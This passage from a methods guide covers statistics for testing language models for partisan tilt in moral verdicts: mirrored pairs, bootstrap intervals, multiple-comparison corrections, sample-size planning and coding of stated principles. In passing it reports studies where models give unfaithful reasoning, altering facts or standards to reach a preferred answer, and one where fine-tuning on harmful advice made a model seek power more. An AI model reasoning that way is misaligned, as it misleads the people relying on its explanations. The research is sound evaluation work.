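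*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a linear mixed model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered estimates when comparing two sets of scores. The extra complexity is therefore most useful when cases have unequal numbers of runs or wordings, or when the tester compares several language models. NIST found that mixed models often gave more precise estimates than simple averages but required more assumptions. With only a few cases, the data contain little information about the variance of vᵢ, so the sign-flip test is a safer main analysis.

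### Comparing the mirrored shift with a paraphrase shift

Editing a case may itself push verdicts in one direction. Suppose an author creates version B by swapping the parties in version A. If version B reads awkwardly, the model might forbid the act more often for that reason alone. Comparing verdicts on version A with verdicts on a paraphrase of it that changes about as much text gives a rough measure of this effect.

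For each case i, let the mirrored shift mᵢ be the verdict probability for version A minus that for version B, and let the paraphrase shift qᵢ be the probability for version A minus that for its paraphrase. If the probabilities average 62% for version A, 50% for version B and 58% for the paraphrase, the mean mirrored shift is 12 points and the mean paraphrase shift is 4. The difference of 8 points is the estimated effect of exchanging the parties.

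The paraphrase shift has to keep its sign so that upward and downward changes can cancel out. Comparing only the sizes of the changes could hide a consistent shift in one direction, as may have happened in the DiscrimEval tests described earlier.

To find the uncertainty in the difference, the tester can use a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the study's own data:

1. Draw as many cases as the study contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
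2. Keep all of each drawn case's wordings and runs.
3. Calculate the mean of mᵢ − qᵢ.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval.

Both shifts use the same runs of version A, so their errors are related. Resampling whole cases preserves this relationship. Yang and colleagues resampled cases this way for flip rates, calculating the effects of the edit and the paraphrase from the same draw. Weng and colleagues also resampled whole items when they tested the safety judges. If the tester wants a p-value instead of an interval, the robot-control study recommends subtracting the observed mean from every difference before resampling. Its researchers had omitted this step in an earlier submission and concluded that the test was invalid.

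The bootstrap is unreliable with few cases. If three cases all shift in the same direction, every resample will shift that way too, and the interval will exclude zero. If shifts are independent and symmetric around zero, all three will have the same sign 25% of the time, so the false-positive rate with three cases is at least 25%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports similar problems in simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation behind most confidence intervals. Even with 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and all the non-Bayesian methods did badly in small paired comparisons.

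Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior distribution of plausible values and update it with the data. Their main simulations give this method an advantage, because they drew the true values from the same distribution that the analysis used as its prior. But even when the two distributions differed, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. Miller relies on that approximation only for evaluations with many questions, so the disagreement is mainly about how many questions are enough.

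A tester can check the analysis by applying it to two sets of reruns of the same prompts, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations, and on his measure of self-interest two of the 95% intervals excluded zero, the number expected by chance. But this check cannot detect the mistake of counting reruns as cases. Both sets use the same prompts, so a prompt's quirks cannot create a difference between them, and even the pooled McNemar test from the ten-case example would pass.

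### Fixing the preferred side

All these tests assume that the tester chose the preferred side without looking at the verdicts under test. A tester who sees which way the results lean and then runs a one-sided test in that direction raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%. *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, guidance from the UK government, lists the general practice as "Hypothesising After the Results are Known".

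Choosing a side separately for each topic is much worse. Suppose a model's verdicts do not depend on who benefits, and testing produces 18 discordant pairs, three in each of six topics. The tester sees that most pairs on safety favour trade unionists while most on pay favour managers, and picks the majority side in each topic as the model's preferred side. Three pairs always split three to nil or two to one, so at least 12 of the 18 will support the tester's choices. In 47% of tests, 14 or more will support them, and the McNemar test will give p = 0.031 or less.

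The simplest safeguard is to write down which side the model is expected to favour on each topic before running it. Testers could record these predictions in the pre-registration step of *PREP-Eval v1.0* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluations. A tester with no prediction can divide the cases at random, use one half to choose the sides and test those choices on the other half. All runs of a case have to stay in the same half. If they were split, the case's quirks would affect both halves, and any pattern they produced in the first would appear again in the second.

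Kaplan used a version of this method. He tested seven aspects of a model's behaviour in a preliminary run, chose the two with the clearest changes for the main study, and wrote new questions for both. Training on harmful medical advice made the model decline extra resources or power less often, by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run and 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17) with the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal, because an effect that stands out in a small sample is often partly due to chance.

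### Many topics and models

A tester who examines 20 topics in each of five models runs 100 tests. If no model has a tilt and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about five tests will still give p < 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0005 here, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The sign-flip test needs at least 12 cases per topic to reach this threshold, since the smallest p-value possible with 12 cases is 2/2¹², or 0.00049. Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next smallest with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

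For an exploratory search, the tester may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported tilts that are false. This allows more discoveries but cannot guarantee that any particular one is real.

Bonferroni can be stricter than necessary when several models answer the same cases, because their results may be related. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (2026), a neuroscience study, allows for related results with a sign-flip test that reverses all of a participant's measurements together and records the largest test statistic from each round. For mirrored pairs, the tester would randomly choose cases in each round, flip the sign of each chosen case's shift in all the models, calculate a t statistic for each model and keep the largest absolute value. A model shows a tilt if the absolute value of its t statistic on the unflipped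 data exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The report should state which tests the correction covers. Yang and colleagues corrected their 120 medical tests in ten groups of 12, so even with no real effects, the full set could produce up to 0.5 false positives on average. The tester can avoid much of this problem by naming one main test beforehand, such as a test of the mean shift over all topics in one model, and labelling the rest as exploratory.

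### Showing that there is no meaningful tilt

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a model is even-handed, because a small or noisy test can miss a large tilt. Supporting that claim requires an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest tilt that would matter, such as 5 points in either direction, and then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a shift of −5 points or lower and one against a shift of +5 or higher. Rejecting both is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

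The results below come from three hypothetical tests with 40 cases each, using intervals based on the t distribution.

| Mean shift | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 point | 4.0 | −7.1 to 9.1 | −5.7 to 7.7 | Cannot establish a tilt or rule out a meaningful one |
| +1 point | 2.0 | −3.0 to 5.0 | −2.4 to 4.4 | No meaningful tilt |
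| +1 point | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | A real tilt, but too small to matter |

Testers must choose the margin before they see the data, because anyone who has seen the interval can always choose a margin that contains it. Weng and colleagues preregistered a 5% threshold for practical importance. Kaplan also used 5 points as a reference but acknowledges that he did not fix it before measuring. He reports the smallest margin that would contain each 90% interval, so readers can apply their own standard.

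An equivalence result for the mean shift does not rule out large quirks. With enough cases, the quirky model would pass even though it treats the parties 40 points differently in every case. The tester should therefore report the variation between cases alongside the mean.

The result also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a Qwen model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two differed in self-interested behaviour by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval well inside the 5-point margin. With reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often than the comparison version.

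## How many cases, wordings and samples a test needs

A tester with a fixed number of model calls has to divide them among new cases, new wordings and reruns. All three make the estimate of a tilt more precise, but by different amounts.

### The variance of the mean shift

Suppose a test has N mirrored pairs, with K wordings of each version and M runs of each wording, which takes 2NKM calls. Its precision depends on three further quantities:

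- C is the variance of the true shifts δᵢ between cases.
- W is the variance of the verdict probability across wordings of one version.
- S is the average of p(1 − p) over all prompts, which is half the average self-disagreement rate.

The variance of the mean signed shift builds up as follows:

1. The share of "permitted" answers in M runs of one prompt has a variance of S/M on average.
2. Each wording's probability also differs from the average for its version, with variance W. The mean over K wordings therefore has variance (W + S/M)/K.
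3. A case's observed shift is the difference between two such means. If their errors are independent, the variances add up to 2W/K + 2S/(KM).
4. The true shifts differ between cases, which adds C.
5. Averaging over N independent cases divides the total by N.

The result is

Var(mean shift) = [C + 2W/K + 2S/(KM)] / N,

and its square root is the standard error. Miller gives a formula with the same structure for comparing two models on one set of questions, but without a separate term for wording.

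### Dividing 1,000 calls

Suppose C = 0.01, W = 0.01 and S = 0.15. The true shift then has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between cases, the verdict probability has a standard deviation of 10 points between wordings, and two runs of one prompt disagree 30% of the time. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 calls. The middle columns give each source's contribution to the variance of the mean, in ten-thousandths.

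| Pairs, wordings, runs | Different prompts | Cases | Wordings | Sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 1, 10 | 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.035 |
| 50, 5, 2 | 500 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.030 |
| 100, 5, 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.027 |
| 500, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.026 |

Sampling contributes the same amount in every row because its term equals 4S divided by the total number of calls, however the tester allocates them. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for tests that use a model as a judge. Adding a new case reduces all three terms, adding a new wording of an existing case reduces the wording and sampling terms, and a rerun reduces only the sampling term. For a fixed number of calls, new cases therefore help most and new wordings come next, whatever the values of C, W and S.

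Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this ranking on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Running every question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and prompt wordings second. When each question was run once with one prompt, the error stopped falling once every question had been used. At larger budgets, adding wordings after that point cut the error to about half.

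Running more calls often takes less effort than writing and checking cases, but extra calls can reduce the standard error only so far. With 50 cases and one wording, even unlimited reruns cannot bring it below 0.024. Five wordings lower that limit to 0.017, and unlimited wordings lower it to 0.014, so getting below 0.014 requires new cases.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats cases as independent draws from the population of interest, but cases built from the same template are not independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) reports that scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates.

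If each template supplies m cases whose shifts have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, 100 cases from ten templates give about as much information as 100/5.5, or 18, independent cases. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, but for whether answers were correct. It may be lower for signed shifts, because anything in a template that makes a model more permissive in both versions cancels out.

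The wordings also have to be independent, both within a case and between versions A and B. They are not independent between versions if the tester writes each wording twice, once with each assignment of the parties. This pairing reduces the noise below 2W, because a verb that raises both probabilities equally doesn't change the shift. The tester should then replace the 2W term with the variance of the shift across wordings.

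Using one question template for every case is more harmful. If the tilt varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points, a test with one template has a true standard error of at least 5 points, however many cases it includes. The calculated interval does not include this error, because it reflects only the differences between cases. In a simulation by Messing, intervals based on one judge model and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. They contained it more often with 100 comparisons, because they were wider.

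*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) compared the two approaches by measuring how often eight models endorse stereotypes. With 200 responses per model, using one template for every statement gave an average error of 10.6 points relative to the results from the full set of 360 templates. Spreading the responses at random over the templates and statements reduced the error to 1.9 points. The single template also fixed features such as the task and the model's assigned role, so wording explains only part of the difference.

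Finally, repeated runs of a prompt have to be independent, and response caching violates this assumption. When Anand (2026) first tried to measure the noise in judge models in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned a stored copy of an earlier response, so the noise appeared to be zero. Anand found the problem by logging each response's identifier.

### Why some reruns are still necessary

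The design with 500 pairs and one run has the smallest standard error in the table, and the tester can estimate that error from the spread of the 500 observed shifts. But with only one run, the tester cannot tell how much of the spread comes from sampling noise and how much from wording or stable differences between cases. The tester also cannot calculate an excess flip rate over reruns.

Rerunning a random subset of the pairs shows how often the model gives different answers to the same prompt, with little loss of precision in the estimated shift. With 1,000 calls, the tester can run 450 pairs once and then run 50 of them again. The standard error of the shift rises only to about 0.027. The 100 rerun prompts have two answers each, which is enough to estimate a self-disagreement rate of 30% to within about nine percentage points.

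The division can also be uneven. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for allocating a budget between coding tasks and repeated runs. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

### How many discordant pairs the sign test needs

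When each version runs once, the power of the test depends on the number of discordant pairs. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If q is the expected share of discordant pairs that favour the preferred side, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power with about

n = [(0.98 + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

discordant pairs. The total number of pairs is n divided by the flip rate.

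| Split of discordant pairs | Discordant pairs needed | Total pairs at a 10% flip rate | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 | 470 | 4 points |
| 60:40 | 194 | 1,940 | 2 points |

These figures use a normal approximation. The exact test needs about 49 discordant pairs for the 70:30 split. Fagerland and colleagues found a similar increase in sample size with the exact test. Averaged over 15 scenarios with a 25-point difference, the exact test needed 49 pairs in total for 80% power, compared with 43 for the mid-p test. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that the published methods for this calculation give slightly different answers and does not recommend any one of them.

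A higher flip rate supplies more discordant pairs, but it makes a signed shift of a given size harder to detect. If the flip rate is 40% and the signed shift is still 4 points, the discordant pairs split 55:45. The test then needs about 783 discordant pairs, or about 1,960 pairs in total, four times as many as at a flip rate of 10%.

### Why a lower temperature does not simply buy precision

Lowering the temperature usually reduces S, because it moves each verdict probability p towards 0 or 1 and so makes p(1 − p) smaller. At temperature zero, S is close to zero. But lowering the temperature can also increase C and W, because cases and wordings whose verdict probabilities differed slightly may now give opposite verdicts.

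Miller illustrates this with true-or-false questions whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 from sampling. At a temperature of 0, the sampling variance disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total variance for single answers is therefore unchanged, and the tester can no longer reduce it with reruns.

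In a mirrored test, changing the temperature also changes the shift. Suppose half the cases have logit gaps of +0.3 and −0.3, and the rest have gaps of 2 and 1, as in the earlier temperature table. At a temperature of 1, every case has a shift of about 15 points, so C is almost zero and S is about 0.20. At temperature zero, half the shifts are 100 points and half are zero, so C is 0.25. With 100 pairs, one wording and ten runs, the standard error is 2 points at a temperature of 1 and 5 points at zero. With only one run, the standard error would be smaller at temperature zero (5 points against 6.3), but the mean shift being estimated would be 50 points instead of 15.

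Reading the label probabilities directly, where possible, removes the sampling term without changing the temperature. In the earlier example, 100 readings (50 pairs with one wording) would give a standard error of 0.024, lower than in any of the four designs with 1,000 calls.

### What ten pairs can show

A study can make many model calls and still be limited by its number of cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with their reasoning mode off or at its minimum and three times with it on. The study collected 2,963 usable responses, but only ten scenarios tested paraphrases and only ten tested demographic details.

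Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of the ten paraphrased scenarios. Madur therefore rejects the hypothesis that paraphrases change verdicts, but acknowledges that the 95% intervals extend about 20 points either way. A model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still have a 24% chance of giving matching verdicts on at least nine of ten.

For the demographic measure, Madur wrote three variants of each of ten scenarios and counted the scenarios in which at least one variant received a different verdict. With reasoning on, the share of such scenarios fell from 30% to 10% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 20% to 10% for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. It stayed at 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Madur calls this a substantial reduction and describes reasoning as a defensible default where fairness matters.

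The largest of these changes is two scenarios. Even if no scenario changed in the other direction, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.5 for DeepSeek and p = 1 for the other two models. Pooling the three models gives at best four changes in one direction and none in the other, or p = 0.125, and treats models that judged the same scenarios as independent. A significant result needs at least six changes in one direction if there are none in the other. If reasoning does remove inconsistency in 20% of scenarios and adds none, the expected number of changes reaches six at about 30 scenarios.

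Like a flip rate, the measure does not record direction. Madur's caveats say so, and the released data include directional information for later work.

The variants are not always matched closely enough to interpret the direction of a switch. In one scenario, DeepSeek's answers without reasoning excused theft by an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and by a working-class parent whose pay was late, citing a parent's duty of care. The answer for a middle-class professional who was "simply not paying" condemned the theft, citing the categorical imperative. The cases differ in need as well as class, so the change of principle may be reasonable.

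Madur also reports that reasoning changed the ethical framework a model named (in 9% to 19% of scenarios) more often than its verdict (1% to 9%). Some of this difference is probably noise, because frameworks also varied more than verdicts when the mode stayed the same. Across three identical runs, the named framework varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, compared with 0 to 7 for verdicts.

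Running the same ten scenarios more times would not have solved the main problem. The study made about 300 calls for each model and mode, enough to run 150 mirrored pairs once. With the variances assumed earlier, that design would give a standard error of 4.7 points and an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point tilt in one model. Madur estimates that all 3,000 calls cost about $30, so writing 150 good pairs would be the main expense.

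### Planning a test

The first step is a pilot that estimates C, W and S. It needs at least two wordings and two runs of each. A pilot with 20 cases, three wordings and four runs takes 480 calls, and the tester can analyse it as follows:

1. Estimate the self-disagreement rate of each prompt from its runs, as described earlier. Half the average rate estimates S.
2. Calculate the variance of the "permitted" shares across the wordings of each version, average the results, and subtract S/M. This estimates W.
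3. Calculate the variance of the observed shifts across cases and subtract 2W/K + 2S/(KM). This estimates C.

With the values assumed earlier, the observed shifts in this pilot would have a variance of about 0.042, of which only 0.01 comes from C. The estimate of C would have a standard error of about 0.013, so it could easily be negative. The tester should therefore plan with both the estimate and a higher value of C.

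Qiu recommends drawing a pilot from at least 15 independent sources. Errors in predicting how much shared templates would increase the standard deviation ranged from −38% to +20% with six sources, and from −12% to +16% with 15 to 24. Qiu's pilot for the maths problems used 2,560 calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to help plan. A pilot of that size is worth running only if several later tests reuse its estimates, and results from earlier tests can sometimes replace it. The pilot and the main test should not share templates.

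The second step is to divide the model calls among cases, wordings and reruns. The tester should write as many independent cases as time allows, word each one several ways across more than one question template, and use the remaining calls for reruns. The table shows three designs that would each have 80% power to detect a 5-point tilt under the earlier assumptions.

| Wordings | Runs | Pairs needed | Calls |
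|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,037 | 2,074 |
| 5 | 1 | 233 | 2,330 |
| 5 | 10 | 63 | 6,300 |

The third design takes three times as many calls as the first but only a sixteenth as many cases. It is also the most sensitive to a mistake about C. If C is 0.03 instead of 0.01, the number of pairs needed rises by about a quarter, to 296, in the second design and doubles, to 126, in the third.

The last step is to check whether the design can detect the smallest shift that matters. For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the smallest detectable shift is about 2.8 standard errors. The smallest tilts that the four designs with 1,000 calls can detect are therefore 9.7, 8.3, 7.6 and 7.2 points. If a 5-point tilt would matter, none of these designs is adequate, and a null result from any of them would be only weak evidence against one. Showing that a model has no tilt as large as 5 points takes about 9%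 more cases than detecting a tilt of that size, even if the true tilt is zero.

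## Measuring the principle a model states, as well as its verdict

Verdicts can show that a model favours trade unionists, but not whether it changes principles to do so. A model can switch principles without changing its verdict. In the bus case, it might permit the push in both versions, citing the number of lives when the trade unionists survive and a duty to rescue when the managers do. Another model might reach different verdicts by changing a factual claim while keeping its principle. It might cite the number of lives both times but forbid the push that saves the managers, claiming only in that version that one body could not stop a bus.

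To distinguish these patterns, the tester records whether the principle switched in each mirrored pair and which side the verdicts favour. The table gives hypothetical results for 100 pairs, with each version run once.

| | Same verdict in both versions | Permitted only when trade unionists benefit | Permitted only when managers benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same principle | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Switched principle | 12 | 14 | 4 |

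Directional switching shows up as a switched principle together with verdicts that favour the preferred side, and 14 pairs here fit that pattern. In another 4 pairs, a switched principle favoured the managers. The tester has to compare the two counts because a model that picked its arguments at random would produce both kinds of pair equally often. An exact McNemar test of 14 against 4 gives p = 0.031.

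In the table, the verdicts favour the trade unionists in 20 pairs and the managers in 8, a signed shift of 12 points. Pairs with a switched principle contribute 10 of those points (14 − 4), and pairs with a single principle contribute the other 2 (6 − 4). A tester who counted only principle switches would report a rate of 30%, although the verdict stayed the same in 12 of those 30 pairs.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

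In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in factual questions, where a contradiction is easier to prove. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Their 4,834 question pairs covered 29 properties, such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the latitude of lakes. They tested 15 model configurations from six developers, plus a base model without instruction training. Each model reasoned step by step before answering Yes or No, and answered every question 10 times at a temperature of 0.7.

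The researchers flagged a pair when it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. With 10 clear answers to each question, this means that at least 15 of the 20 were the same word.
2. Over all the questions about the same property and comparison, such as which of two books is shorter, the share of Yes answers was at least 5 points away from one half.
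3. The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that group-level lean.

A model that answered by tossing a coin would meet the first condition in about 4% of pairs. It would almost never meet the second, because a group contains about 1,700 answers on average and chance rarely moves that many answers 5 points from an even split. But the conditions do not exclude a model that guesses with a slight bias toward one answer. If it answered Yes 60% of the time regardless of the question, about 12.6% of its pairs would meet all three conditions, although its true accuracy gap would be only 20 points in each.

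| Model | Flagged pairs | Flagged pairs with switched arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short extended thinking | 0.04% | 0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The last row represents only two pairs.

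GPT-4o-mini's rate is close to what the mildly leaning guesser would produce, but other results suggest that its leans are larger than the guesser's. When Arcuschin and colleagues kept only half of the responses, its rate fell from 13.7% to 13.1%, whereas the guesser's would have risen to about 17%. The rate was also stable across temperatures. It was 13.1% at temperature 0.3, 13.7% at 0.7 and 12.7% at 1.0. The researchers did not repeat the temperature check on other models.

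For eight models with relatively low rates, the researchers raised the number of responses to 100 per question. On average, 76% of a model's flagged pairs still met the conditions. This average counts each model equally, even though one had two flagged pairs and another had about 90. Weighting by pairs lowers it to about 70%.

Ambiguous questions are another possible source of error. A reviewer checked 300 pairs that had passed the ambiguity filter and judged 2% of them ambiguous. That rate is too low to explain GPT-4o-mini's result, but it is higher than the flagged rate for nine of the configurations.

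The published rate counts only pairs with a gap in the direction the group leans. A test of direction would also require the number of pairs with an equally large gap in the opposite direction, just as the 14 pairs in the first table have to be compared with the 4 beside them.

### Recoding answers that ought to differ

One flagged pair concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat. It typically reasoned, correctly, that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. It also answered No in 126 of 200 runs when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. In many of these runs, its reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, an objection that would apply equally to the first question.

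A consistent model gives the same verdict on both halves of a mirrored moral pair, but it must give opposite answers when asked whether the river is further south and whether the salt flat is. The tester therefore has to recode each answer as accepting or rejecting one fixed claim, here that the salt flat is further south. Answering No to the river question or Yes to the salt flat question accepts the claim. Gemini accepted it in 99% of runs when that meant answering No and in at most 37% when that meant answering Yes, so the signed shift toward No is at least 62 points.

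If Gemini answered each question once, it would say No twice in about 62% of pairs (0.99 × 0.63) and give opposite answers in about 37%. Without recoding, a tester who treated opposite answers as flips would report a flip rate of 37%, even though the model was consistent in those pairs.

Gemini changed the standard it applied, which resembles a switch of principle. In other pairs, models kept the standard but changed the facts they stated. Gemini 1.5 Pro put the novel *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages in both versions of a question, but changed its figure for *The Great Hunt* in ways that supported a Yes to each. It gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in 7 of 10 runs when asked whether that book was longer, and about 600 pages in all 10 runs when asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer.

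Arcuschin and colleagues used a model to sort the flagged pairs by what had changed. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the median share with switched arguments was 45%, and the median share with switched arguments but unchanged facts was 18%. They caution that the categories overlap and that agreement on them was only moderate. The figures still suggest that a tester who codes only principles will miss many cases where a model reaches its preferred answer by adjusting the facts. Moral cases should therefore have a separate code for factual claims that differ between the two versions.

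The preferred side in these experiments is a word, Yes or No. A bias towards one word can also look like favouritism in moral verdicts, as the next section explains.

### Turning reasons into categories

Moral questions have no answer key, so the tester needs a fixed list of principles and a rule for assigning answers to them. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, built such a list of 16 reasons by reading about 100 model responses. Eight are consequentialist, including saving the most lives, those with the longest to live and those who will contribute most to society. The other eight are deontological, including treating everyone as equals, protecting the vulnerable, following the law and sparing the innocent before the guilty.

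Samway and colleagues applied the list to 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two individuals or groups. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the reasons in each piece of reasoning, most relevant first. Responses contained 1.72 reasons on average, so a tester who wants one principle per response needs a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the one presented as decisive.

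To check the coding model, two graduate students coded some of the responses by hand. About 85% of the model's labels matched theirs (precision), and it found about 86% of the labels they had assigned (recall). These figures rest mainly on one student, who coded 64 responses, while the other coded eight. The students agreed closely (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but that figure is based on only those eight responses. A mirrored test would need a larger check, with separate figures for versions A and B, because errors that differ between the versions would distort its results most.

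The number of switches a tester finds depends on how finely the list divides the reasons. Suppose a model saves a child in one answer because the child has longest to live, and in another because children are vulnerable. The model has switched between the two families of theory. If the second answer instead cites the child's future contribution to society, the model has switched among the 16 reasons but stayed within one family. A finer list can only add switches, so the tester should settle the level of detail before reading any answers.

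The order of reasoning and decision also affects which principles a model states. Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. The difference averaged 0.05 when models reasoned before deciding and 0.23 when they decided first and explained afterwards. If version A asked for reasons first and version B asked for the verdict first, the stated principles would differ because of the order alone. Models also gave more consequentialist reasons when the two groups differed in size, which is sensible because the number of lives can settle the question only when the groups are unequal. A mirrored pair avoids this problem by using the same numbers in both versions.

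### How coding errors create switches

Suppose a coder sorts answers into two families and gets each one wrong 10% of the time at random. When a model relies on the same principle in both halves of a pair, the coder reports a switch if exactly one of the two labels is wrong. The chance of that is

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

A model that never switches would therefore appear to switch in nearly one pair in five. Errors also hide 18% of real switches. If s is the true switch rate, the coder will report

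0.18 + 0.64s

on average. A reported rate of 30%, as in the first table, would then mean a true rate of about 19%.

Let cA and cB be the shares of version A and version B answers that rely on a consequentialist principle. Random errors that occur at the same rate in both versions shrink the observed difference between cA and cB, but they do not create a difference where there is none. With a 10% error rate, for example, the observed difference is 80% of the true one.

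But random coding errors can still put pairs in the signature cell. Suppose a model always cites the same principle within a pair but permits the act only for trade unionists in 40 pairs and only for managers in 10. The coder will wrongly record switches in about 7 of the 40 and 2 of the 10. This looks like directional switching, although the direction comes entirely from the verdicts. A tester should therefore report the difference between cA and cB alongside the table and correct the table for the measured error rate.

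A coder who can see the parties can create a shift in principle where none exists. Suppose 40% of answers to each version are clearly consequentialist, 40% are clearly deontological and 20% could be either. A coder who expects the model to favour trade unionists might read the unclear answers as consequentialist when trade unionists survive and as deontological when managers do. The coded consequentialist share would then be 60% in the first version and 40% in the second, a 20-point difference even though the mix of answers is the same. A second coder with the same expectation would not catch the problem.

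The remedy is to hide who benefits:

1. Replace every name, job and group label with neutral terms, such as "the individual" and "the group".
2. Remove the verdict. A coder who sees "permitted" may assume a consequentialist principle, which would make principles and verdicts agree automatically.
3. Shuffle the answers from all cases and versions, and show them one at a time so that coders cannot compare the halves of a pair.
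4. Ask the coders to guess which side benefited. If they do better than chance, some clue remains, such as a remark about union dues.

Hiding the parties also matters when the coder is a model, since it may share the tested model's associations. Samway and colleagues gave their coding model only the reasoning, not the separate line stating the decision, but the reasoning still named the people involved and often revealed the choice. They were measuring how often models use each family of reasons, so this is a smaller problem than it would be in a mirrored test.

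### Principles also change when the parties do not

Sampling affects the principle as well as the verdict. If an answer relies on principle k with probability fₖ, two runs of the identical prompt cite different principles with probability

1 − Σ fₖ².

The reasoning model in the earlier example permitted the push in 40% of runs, citing one principle, and forbade it in the rest, citing a second principle in 35% of runs and a third in 25%. Two runs picked at random would differ in principle 65.5% of the time and in verdict 48% of the time.

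Suppose this model treats both versions of the bus case identically. With one run of each, 24% of pairs would show a switched principle and a verdict for the trade unionists, and another 24% would show a switched principle and a verdict for the managers. Nearly half the pairs would look like favouritism justified by principle if each were read alone, although the model favours neither group.

A model can also change principle within a single answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, gave three models 1,200 moral scenarios and had them reason in four steps. A scoring model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. Depending on the model, the leading theory changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of moves from one step to the next, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers.

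Those figures probably overstate real changes. The leading theory at a step often had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small coding error could change which theory led. Overall, the points were spread almost evenly, with an entropy above 93% of the maximum. The comparison with human coders does little to resolve this problem. The cosine similarity was 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions, but a coder who gave every theory 20 points would score 0.90 against a true division of 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 without identifying the leading theory. The prompt also encouraged change, because its third step was to consider several perspectives, and all three models moved towards utilitarianism at that step.

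A change of principle within an answer is not necessarily a fault. Human annotators considered the detected changes logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found that requiring a single theory throughout structured reasoning lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. People often weigh consequences against rights before reaching a decision, and a model that does the same in both versions is not switching principles from one version to the other.

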